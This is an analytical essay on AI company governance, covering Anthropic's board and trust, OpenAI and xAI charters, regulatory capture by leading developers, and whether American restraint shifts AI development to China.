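Founders have a large say at three of the four companies, regardless of their charters. If those three behave alike, the market or the founders' influence could explain it.

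### Where the charters made little difference

In her November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque compared the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies did. All three promise to benefit humanity and accept that AI matters too much to leave to ordinary business incentives. But she found that they put money first when it conflicted with their mission, whatever their legal structure. She attributes this to the cost of building AI. Anthropic had raised more than $30 billion by September 2025 and still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

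The need for outside money can't be the whole explanation, because Alphabet made a profit of more than $100 billion in 2025 and could pay for a great deal of caution itself. If it still puts money first, the cause is more likely to be competition for customers or what its managers want. Such comparisons may also understate companies' restraint, since outsiders see the models a company releases but seldom hear about the ones it holds back.

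The companies' rules on military work fit Lévesque's finding. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024, when a charity still fully controlled it. Anthropic made exceptions for some government intelligence work that June, and Google abandoned a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. All three companies had loosened their rules within 13 months, despite having different charters. They may have been pursuing the same contracts, though the war in Ukraine had also changed many people's minds about military technology.

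But the companies later diverged. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and early in 2026 it pressed them to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can stop defence contractors from using its products. OpenAI quickly signed its own agreement, which it said contained similar limits. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic's prospectus still listed the Pentagon among the risks to its business.

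Anthropic and OpenAI were both public benefit corporations by then, so legal form alone can't explain why Anthropic refused and OpenAI signed. Anthropic's trust might, but the views of the people in charge seem a simpler explanation. The refusal also counts against the claim that competition leaves no room for principle, because Anthropic risked far more than a $200 million contract and kept growing.

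### xAI gives up its benefit status

Musk set up xAI in March 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, that state's version of the PBC. By 9 May 2024, while he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission, xAI had dropped that status. It raised $6 billion later that month. xAI didn't announce the change in status at the time, so outsiders can't tell whether investors had asked for it. CNBC reported the change more than a year later.

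It is hard to find any effect of benefit status on safety at xAI. The company held the status for only about 14 months and had no model on the market for the first half of that time, so there is little conduct to compare. It published its first draft safety framework in February 2025, after it had become an ordinary corporation. It did so because it and 15 other companies had promised such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A joint promise with rivals therefore led xAI to publish a framework when its charter had not, although xAI did not always do what it had promised. The episode mainly shows that benefit status offers little protection when one man controls the company and can drop the status without telling anyone.

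### Who elects Anthropic's board

Anthropic's charter is much harder to undo. Its prospectus describes five classes of stock, three of which carry votes but no claim on profits. The Associated Press explained how the seven board seats are filled once the company is listed.

| Seats | Who chooses the director | Who can block the choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Three** | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nobody |
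| **Three** | Stockholders, with the founders casting 50.1% of the votes | Nobody, if the founders agree |
| **One** | The trust | The board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control |

The trust therefore elects a majority only if the committee accepts its candidate for the seventh seat. It also needs the committee's consent to remove that director. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee, according to a Reuters story, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

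If the founders wanted to release a new model and the trustees wanted to hold it back, the trustees couldn't order a delay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or daily management. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) mentions that they have a right to advance notice of certain key actions by the board. They could then replace their three directors with people who favour waiting, but they would still lose by four votes to three if the founders' three directors and the seventh all voted for release.

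An empty board seat can matter too. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), published shortly before the company filed its prospectus, explained that the trust had filled only three of its four board seats in early October and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. He would therefore have decided any vote that split the board three against three.

The founders hold their 50.1% through a single share that belongs to a company they own together. New stock can't dilute it, and they would keep the votes even if they gave away nearly all their other shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the prospectus as saying that public stockholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, however, the special share's votes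 are divided in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares, which gives outside investors more influence.

The special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, which slows a bidder trying to replace the directors. The trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the special share is gone, but thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its four current members are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They could judge whether managers are being honest with them, but would depend on others to tell them how dangerous a model is.

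### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic introduced its trust in 2023, it said in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that most changes would need the trustees' consent. But a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without that consent, and the majority required would grow as the trust gained power. The full agreement was never published, so outsiders could not check how large these majorities had to be.

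Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. Employees have a separate class of stock for this purpose, with voting rights on only a few matters. If he is right, the power to override the trustees has moved from investors towards insiders. This shift protects the trust from a hostile bidder but not from a staff revolt like the one that defeated OpenAI's board, and Anthropic's employees own much of its stock.

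### What investors learn about safety decisions

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported. It also discloses the directors' balancing duty, so investors have little basis to complain later that they expected the company to maximise profit.

The filing says less about what Anthropic would give up for safety. Mowshowitz thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it. On his reading, Anthropic will let in outside evaluators on its own but believes the whole industry must accept a slower pace. The filing also presents AI that helps build better AI as the core of the business plan, and says Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

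Anthropic clearly states here that competition is the main obstacle to restraint, and it does so in a document where false statements can be expensive. But lawyers write such documents to prevent lawsuits. A company could be sued for breaking a promise to investors either to pause for a long time or to move fast, while saying that restraint depends on the rest of the industry commits Anthropic to very little.

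### Ben & Jerry's and the danger of overreach

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue in a 2026 paper that directors whom investors can't dismiss may overreach and hurt both investors and the mission. Most critics of these structures fear instead that investors will weaken the mission. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026) summarises the paper.

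Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and largely choose its own members. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in territories under Israeli control. Lawsuits followed, and several American state pension funds sold their Unilever investments. Fried and Reiter think the dispute contributed to billions of dollars in lost market value. Unilever then transferred the rights to sell the products in Israel and the territories, so the sales continued. The paper calls this outcome "double trouble" because investors had lost money and the board had not achieved its aim.

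Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman. The board put investors' money at risk and lost the dispute, and several prominent safety researchers later left. Anthropic seemed safer to Fried and Reiter because, before its listing, a supermajority of investors could remove the trust. They call this a "kill switch" and accept that it also makes the trustees less able to insist on safety.

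The comparison has limits, because Ben & Jerry's board took a side in a bitter political dispute, whereas few investors would defend releasing a model that could attack hospitals. The mission also suffered at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI because someone found a way round the guardians, which could equally be an argument for giving guardians more power. Unilever did so by transferring rights, which a better contract might have prevented, but no contract could have made OpenAI's staff stay. Fried and Reiter's warning therefore seems most relevant to AI companies when guardians try to dismiss a popular leader, and less relevant when they refuse to approve a single release.

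Anthropic argues that guardians with no financial interest in the company can weigh the public's interests alongside those of stockholders. The founders' holdings show why this might matter. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost each of them $2 billion on paper. Even after giving away the 80% of their equity that they have pledged, each would lose $400 million, while a trustee would lose nothing. The trust is also a "purpose trust", meaning its trustees serve a stated aim and have no beneficiaries to pay.

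But the trustees' lack of greed does not give them power over people with a lot to lose, as OpenAI's directors discovered. The trust has not publicly opposed Anthropic's managers on any major decision. Anthropic's safety policy called for the board to consult the trust before changing the policy, so the trustees presumably knew in advance about the company's February 2026 decision to drop its pledge to pause. They may have agreed with the change, or objected in private and lost.

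### The training delay and the share price

Anthropic announced its training delay of at least six weeks on 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. At the public offering's $1.5 trillion valuation, a 7% rise is worth about $105 billion.

The company's shares did not fall, which suggests that investors do not punish all restraint. The company had said it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with the model's safety and security by January. It was also moving more than 100 employees, some of them senior, from the teams that build models to work such as alignment and security. Investors who wanted speed above all else had good reason to sell, but there were evidently too few of them to push the price down.

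The rise does not show that investors like restraint, however, because they had other news to consider. Over the weekend, people in the industry had been spreading rumours that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption with AI. Anthropic had not confirmed them when the market opened, but it published four papers on cryptography that day, according to The Record. Buyers that morning may have been excited about a technical breakthrough and indifferent to the delay. Some investors may also have welcomed the proposals for legislation in Amodei's essay.

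Chance is another possibility. If the shares typically moved by 4% a day, they would rise by 7% or more on about one trading day in 25 with no particular cause. Nobody knew how much they typically moved, because they had traded on only six days before the announcement.

The delay also cost too little to be much of a test. Anthropic kept selling its existing models, so its current revenue was safe. Suppose the new model would bring in an extra $20 billion a year. Six weeks without it would cost about $2.3 billion, or 0.15% of the company's value. If investors had marked the shares down by that amount, nobody could have distinguished the drop from ordinary price movements. A year's delay that let rivals take half of Anthropic's customers would be a stronger test.

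The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated from a model that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, and the company can use what it learns when training starts. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research attracted less attention but could matter more. In the group's model, keeping to that wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress would postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks.

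Anthropic was also unusually free of financial pressure that month. Anthropic (2026) reported receiving about $91.6 billion from the public offering, before costs. It had raised another $26 billion by selling non-voting shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Investors could sell their shares after the announcement but could not take that money back. A company still closing a funding round might have thought harder about the timing.

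Even so, the delay is slight evidence against the prospectus's claim that pacing was a matter for the whole industry. Five weeks after telling investors this, Anthropic slowed down a little by itself, so it could evidently delay at least that much despite competition.

The episode also doesn't show whether Anthropic's charter made the delay possible. The founders' votes would have protected Amodei from angry stockholders under any charter. Alphabet's founders could protect their managers in the same way, and a court would almost certainly treat a six-week delay by an ordinary corporation as a business decision. The charter would matter more if the trustees wanted a long delay and the founders did not. The outcome could then depend on the seventh director, whom the trust can't appoint without the nominating committee's consent.

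## Whether common rules would entrench the largest companies

The leading AI developers have asked for rules that would also bind smaller companies trying to catch up with them. Critics suspect that binding these competitors is part of the appeal. If a safety law costs a start-up more, relative to its size, than it costs Anthropic or OpenAI, it could protect the leaders from competition as well as from the pressure to rush.

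### Theories of capture

The suspicion that regulation protects established companies has a long history in economics. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that an industry usually obtains its own regulation and benefits from it. Cash subsidies from the government would attract newcomers who would share the money, so established companies prefer rules that keep newcomers out. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted any new major airlines since its creation in 1938.

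Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), explained how such rules can win public support. Baptists backed laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers liked them because the closures removed their legal competition. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for laws that also made the bootleggers money. In AI, safety groups might be the Baptists and the leading developers the bootleggers. A chief executive who fears AI and owns billions of dollars of shares in an AI company could be both.

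Regulatory capture can favour smaller companies. Stigler pointed out that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refiners quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest 3.8%. AI start-ups are numerous and popular with politicians, so they might win similar favours.

### Fixed costs and thresholds

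Suppose a law requires tests, audits and reports that cost every developer $10 million a year. A company with annual revenue of $100 million would spend 10% of its revenue, and perhaps its whole profit, on compliance. A company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, as Anthropic had in the summer of 2026, would spend about 0.015% of its revenue.

The start-up in this example could not train a frontier model anyway. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) quotes an economist who said that the worry about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" to training runs that cost a billion dollars. A fixed cost of $10 million adds 1% to the cost of such a run. Fixed costs matter mainly if the law applies to companies well behind the frontier.

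Legislators can exempt those companies, as California does by applying its main duties only above $500 million in revenue. But a threshold can discourage growth. A company that keeps 20% of its revenue as profit would make $100 million just below the threshold. Above it, where the company has to pay the $10 million, it would need revenue of $550 million to make the same profit. A company that expected to end up between $500 million and $550 million would therefore make more profit by staying just below the threshold. A start-up that tripled its revenue every year would pass through that range in about a month, so it would have little reason to limit its growth.

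Companies sometimes stay small to avoid a rule. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened American accounting rules, and regulators delayed some of the most expensive ones for companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that companies that remained under this limit invested less and paid out more cash than comparable companies.

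Raising compliance costs gradually with revenue avoids most of the problem. If the cost rose evenly from nothing at $500 million of revenue to $10 million at $1 billion, another $1 million of revenue would add $200,000 of profit and only $20,000 of compliance costs. In its blueprint for federal regulation, OpenAI promises not to burden start-ups, but the Institute for Security and Technology objects that the blueprint sets no threshold and does not say who would pay. The required audits could therefore act as a "tollbooth" for any start-up about to reach the frontier.

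### Rules modelled on the leaders, and regulators who need them

A law can also favour the leaders by requiring what they already do. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want this because they avoid new spending while their rivals are forced to catch up. When Stelling and colleagues scored companies' safety frameworks, Anthropic got 34% and Cohere, a much smaller developer, got 8%. A law that required every company to match Anthropic would require almost no new spending from Anthropic but would force Cohere to redo its safety framework from scratch. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) report in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* that Cohere is among the competitors that have pushed back against the leaders' calls for regulation.

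That would be unfair to Cohere only if the extra precautions did little good. The public has a different reason to worry, because a score of 34% leaves a lot of room for improvement, and a law that froze the leaders' current practice would excuse them from improving.

Regulators may also depend on the companies they oversee. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. The Institute for Security and Technology found an example in OpenAI's blueprint, under which the government's AI office would design its test methods with the developers it was testing.

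The prospect of a job in industry may also influence officials. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether such moves already distort AI policy. Some expected the problem to grow once there were rules to interpret, because the people who wrote them would be valuable to the industry.

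### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, restricts what companies may do with personal data. In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied its effect on the vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor counts. Throughout 2018, they used software posing as a user in France to visit more than 27,000 popular sites, and recorded which vendors each site used.

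A week after the law took effect, sites were using 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the big ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, mostly to the relative benefit of Google and Facebook. Both changes had disappeared by the end of the year, except in advertising, which was still 6.3% more concentrated.

The figures for the first week are the most reliable, because the researchers had no clean control group and vendor use had been growing for years. The later recovery may also be partly due to weak enforcement. Regulators fined no one in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have gone back to their old vendors once they saw that no one was being punished. A law enforced from the start might have a more lasting effect.

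Customers dropped the small vendors, possibly because they trusted large ones to comply. A hospital that feared legal trouble might choose an AI supplier the same way. Exempting small developers would not help with this and might make it worse, since customers could assume that nobody had checked the product. Letting small developers volunteer for the same audit as large ones, at public expense, might work better.

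Most of the 17 experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in January and February 2024 feared instead that the industry would obtain weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed effects on competition, and most did not think the industry had already captured American policy. The experts came from government, universities and civil society, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The group was small, and some of its opinions are out of date. One expert said AI companies weren't seeking protection from competitors because their products were not yet a commercial success, which is no longer the case.

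### What AI companies pay for

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million, though it also lobbies on issues besides AI (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million, Microsoft $5 million, Anthropic $3.5 million and OpenAI $2.2 million (Digi.no, *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times).

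Much more money has gone into elections, mainly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on a race if they don't coordinate with the candidate. Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) puts spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors, but that includes money for groups that do not disclose their donors.

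The money supports two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

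The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law who ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat was not a clear vote against regulation.

The companies' positions on particular rules are also mixed:

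- **OpenAI** opposed SB 1047, California's strict bill of 2024. By September 2026 it was backing independent audits (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*) and was the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*).
- **Anthropic** said that the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs. In June 2026 it proposed tests like those for aircraft, with a government power to block or reverse a release.
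- **Google** opposed SB 1047. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a newer disagreement, over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months.
- **Meta** opposed SB 1047 too. In 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the other three signed.

If safety rules mainly protected the leading companies, we would expect those companies to fund campaigns for the rules and investors in start-ups to fund campaigns against them. Andreessen and Horowitz fit this pattern, since their firm invests in many young companies. Brockman does not, because he helps run one of the leading companies but gives to the network that wants lighter rules. Ball observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that in recent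 decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for new barriers against competitors.

Wei and colleagues use "capture" for weakening rules as well as strengthening them, so Brockman's gifts could still be called an attempt at capture. But if both supporting and opposing a rule count as evidence of capture, we learn little from a company's position. Asking what a particular rule would do to the company's rivals is more useful.

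Limits on pace can narrow the leader's advantage or preserve it, depending on their form. Suppose the leader's capability is 100 and a follower's is 80. If the law caps capability at 110 for a few years, the leader soon has to stop and the follower can catch up. If the law instead lets each company improve by 10 points a year, the leader stays 20 points ahead while the law lasts. OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human ability resembles the cap, at least until the limit rises. Amodei's required wait before a much stronger model can help build its successor is closer to the yearly allowance, so it would do more to preserve a lead.

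### Critics of industry-led slowing, and a reply

Karpf accepts that Amodei's fears are genuine but thinks they come second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to put off Anthropic's stock market listing. He complains that Amodei wants the government to impose Anthropic's existing tests and audits on everyone. He compares evaluators inside AI companies to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Enron also paid Andersen for consulting, which gave the auditors a reason not to upset their client. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could enforce the law more aggressively. That would not require the industry's help in writing new rules.

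Even if Karpf is right about who benefits, the rules might still be worth having. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's view that a rule can improve health or safety and also reduce competition. Large drug companies can more easily afford to prove that a medicine works than small ones can, but few people would abolish the requirement.

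Suppose a safety law lets the leading AI companies charge their customers an extra $5 billion a year, but cuts the annual chance of a $2 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The law prevents $10 billion of expected harm a year, so the public gains overall. If exempting harmless models cut the extra charges to $1 billion without adding to the danger, the law would be better still. The incumbents' gain is therefore a reason to improve the law's design, but not enough reason to reject it.

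Having fewer competitors might reduce the danger. In most versions of the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, each additional team makes disaster more likely. But companies protected from competition would have more money to spend on weakening the law later, which the model leaves out.

### Whether purpose reform escapes the problem

Purpose reform is easier on small companies, at least in its mild forms. To become a public benefit corporation, a start-up has to do little more than pay a lawyer and write a report every two years. Stricter versions would cost more. If the three safety experts whom Fan and Nguyen want on every AI start-up's board each charged $300,000 a year, a company with $10 million in annual revenue would spend 9% of it on them. The few qualified people might also prefer to join the boards of better-known companies.

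Founders and their lawyers write the charters and can use them to entrench themselves. If a legislature gave founders across the industry the voting control that Anthropic's founders have, it would also protect founders who care little about safety.

Companies can influence corporate law as well. Delaware gets a large part of its budget from companies that incorporate there, and committees of its corporate lawyers draft most changes to its corporate statute. In March 2025, after several well-known companies had left or threatened to leave, the state made it harder for stockholders to challenge deals with controlling owners and to inspect company records. A federal charter would not end this influence, because the same lobbyists would lobby Congress as it wrote the charter.

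### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Size thresholds** | Fixed costs | A small company may build a dangerous model |
| **Open rule-making** | Rules modelled on the leaders' practice | It is slow, and companies can afford to take part more than others can |
| **Public funding for experts** | Dependence on the industry's knowledge | Congress can cut the budget |
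| **Waiting periods before changing sides** | Dependence on the industry for jobs | They may put off good recruits |

In open rule-making, an agency publishes a draft, invites comments and explains its decision. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that this process could stop revisions from "sliding into capture" and that OpenAI's blueprint omits it. But an open process can still favour businesses. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) studied comments on 40 American rules and found that businesses had sent more than half of the comments and that agencies tended to change the rules in the direction businesses wanted. An agency could disclose its meetings with companies and pay independent researchers to comment.

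Public money probably matters most, because it would let an agency hire experts who can tell when a company's technical argument is wrong. Karpf says that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Hiring 200 specialists at that salary would cost $80 million a year, or roughly 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its current rate. The government could raise the money through a levy on frontier developers in proportion to their revenue, so newcomers would pay little. One risk is that developers would negotiate terms with their regulator, as American drug companies do. Those companies have paid fees towards the review of their products since 1992, and every five years they negotiate the fees and review deadlines. Congress could avoid such negotiations by fixing the AI levy in law.

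Decent pay would also make waiting periods easier to impose. An engineer who earns a fifth of the industry's salary is unlikely to accept a two-year ban on joining a developer after leaving the agency. Officials who come from industry should have to sell their shares and stay out of decisions about their former employers. The field is so small that an agency that refused to hire anyone from industry would find few people who knew how to test a frontier model.

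## Whether restraint at home moves AI development abroad

A law that binds all American AI developers does not cover their competitors in China. If those competitors win customers from slower American companies, or use the time to catch up, some of the danger moves abroad instead of disappearing.

Climate policy has a similar problem. A carbon tax may shut a steelworks in one country and lead another country's steelworks to produce more. Economists call this leakage and measure it as

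leakage rate = rise in emissions abroad ÷ cut in emissions at home.

For AI, we can replace emissions with risky development. Suppose a law cuts risky development in the United States by 10 units and foreign developers respond by adding 3. The leakage rate is 30%, and risky development worldwide falls by 7 units. If the rate were above 100%, the law would increase risky development worldwide. The rate could also be negative, if foreign developers slowed down too.

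In climate policy, leakage is the share of emissions cuts at home that is offset by increases abroad, and most estimates of it are well below 100%. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion (2014) pooled 25 studies, mostly computer simulations, and found leakage rates of about 5 to 25%, with an average of 14%. No comparable estimate is known for AI.

A tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever it comes from, but a unit of AI development may do more harm in some countries than in others. If weaker safeguards made foreign developers' work twice as dangerous, their 3 extra units would do as much harm as 6 American units, and the net gain would fall to 4. The law would do more harm than good only if foreign work were more than 3.3 times as dangerous as American work.

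### Customers, companies and time

Customers can move abroad fastest, by switching to a foreign developer's model. The latest model from Moonshot, a Chinese developer, costs $2 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $10 per million of output (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That is half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored only slightly higher on one index of ability. Customers who switch also help fund the training of Moonshot's next model.

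Common rules may push more risky work abroad than one company's restraint would, yet reduce the total danger more. Suppose one American company cuts its risky work by 10 units on its own. If its American rivals add 6 units and foreign developers add 1, the worldwide total falls by only 3. If a law instead cut risky work across the whole American industry by 10 units, customers would have fewer alternatives at home and foreign developers might add 3 units, but the worldwide total would still fall by 7.

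Companies would find it harder to move. A frontier developer needs enormous data centres, which take years to build, and the US government controls exports of the most advanced chips. Researchers can leave more easily, though many would have to move abroad and work in another language to join a Chinese company.

Foreign developers can also use an American slowdown to catch up. Suppose American companies would build a dangerously capable model in 12 months and Chinese companies in 19. If the Americans take 4 months longer, the world has 4 more months to prepare. If they take 12 months longer, the Chinese companies get there first, so the world gains only 7 months and the other 5 months of American delay add no time to prepare.

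### How far behind Chinese models are

How much delay is useful therefore depends partly on the size of the American lead. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He took the score of the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and looked for the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored as high. The research group Epoch AI has made similar comparisons with its own index. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests, 8 of them with private questions.

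| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Raschka** | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with proprietary models, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| **Epoch AI** | Chinese models with the US frontier since 2023, in data that end in December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| **Epoch AI** | Open-weight models with closed ones since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| ***How far behind are open models?*** | Open models with closed ones, on public tests | 4 to 6 months |
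| ***How far behind are open models?*** | Open models with closed ones, on private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Raschka's figure is the most recent, but it changes quickly. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The figure may also be too small. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably a better guide to ability. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

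Some reports measure the gap in points instead of months. Caixin Global (2026) cites Stanford University's finding that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart. We can't tell from this small difference how long Chinese developers would need to catch up. An American lead of three to ten months seems the most reasonable reading of the figures overall.

### What an American slowdown would do to the gap

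The current gap between American and Chinese models may be a poor guide to what would happen if American companies slowed down, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They distinguish the abilities Chinese developers produce with their own chips, researchers and data from those they get from the United States, for instance through smuggled chips, spying or the use of American models. An American slowdown would reduce some of that help.

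Let *g* be the American lead in months, and suppose that each month of American delay also delays Chinese developers by *d* months. American companies can then slow down by

*g*/(1 − *d*)

months before they lose the lead. If the lead is 7 months and Chinese developers don't depend on American progress at all (*d* = 0), the answer is 7. If *d* is one half, it is 14. Any *d* above 0 also means that Chinese developers do less risky work during the slowdown than they otherwise would have done, so this part of the leakage is negative.

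Much of the dispute about *d* concerns distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The expensive American model had to answer each question only once, and the team could then reuse the answers.

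A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since Washington wants to justify restrictions and Chinese developers want credit for their work.

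Kimi K3.1 Pro offers some evidence against the American view. She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026) points out in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot improved its model after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. Moonshot also attributed the gains of its previous model, Kimi K3, to original design changes. But Moonshot could have collected outputs from American models before the defences improved, and no defence is likely to stop all copying. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. It seems likely that *d* is above 0, but nobody has shown that it is as high as one half.

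The effect of an American slowdown on distillation would also depend on the form the slowdown takes. If a company delays training its next model but keeps selling the current one, as Anthropic is doing, Chinese developers can keep distilling the current model and lose out only when the next one arrives late.

### The limit on chips

A developer that already uses every chip it can get cannot speed up much just because its rivals slow down. Brookings attributes Chinese developers' shortage of computing power to American export controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. According to The Decoder, a policy paper by Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

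Export controls also limit a kind of leakage that matters a great deal in climate policy. When one country burns less oil, the price falls and other countries burn more. Similarly, if American developers bought fewer chips, Nvidia would have more to sell elsewhere, and without export controls Chinese developers could buy them. But Chinese companies still buy American chips from smugglers and rent them in foreign data centres, and a slowdown of several years would give Huawei time to improve its own.

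### A Chinese developer that held something back

Foreign developers may also show restraint. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

That fits the definition of restraint, though the sacrifice was small and the model is still much better at hacking than its predecessor. Anyone can download the weights, so someone else could train the missing skills back in. It isn't clear whether Moonshot acted out of concern for safety, to reassure foreign customers or for some other reason. Still, its decision counts against the assumption that Chinese developers will always take advantage of American caution. In the racing model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues,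 a credible slowdown by one company leads its competitors to slow down too, which would be negative leakage.

### Export controls or an international slowdown

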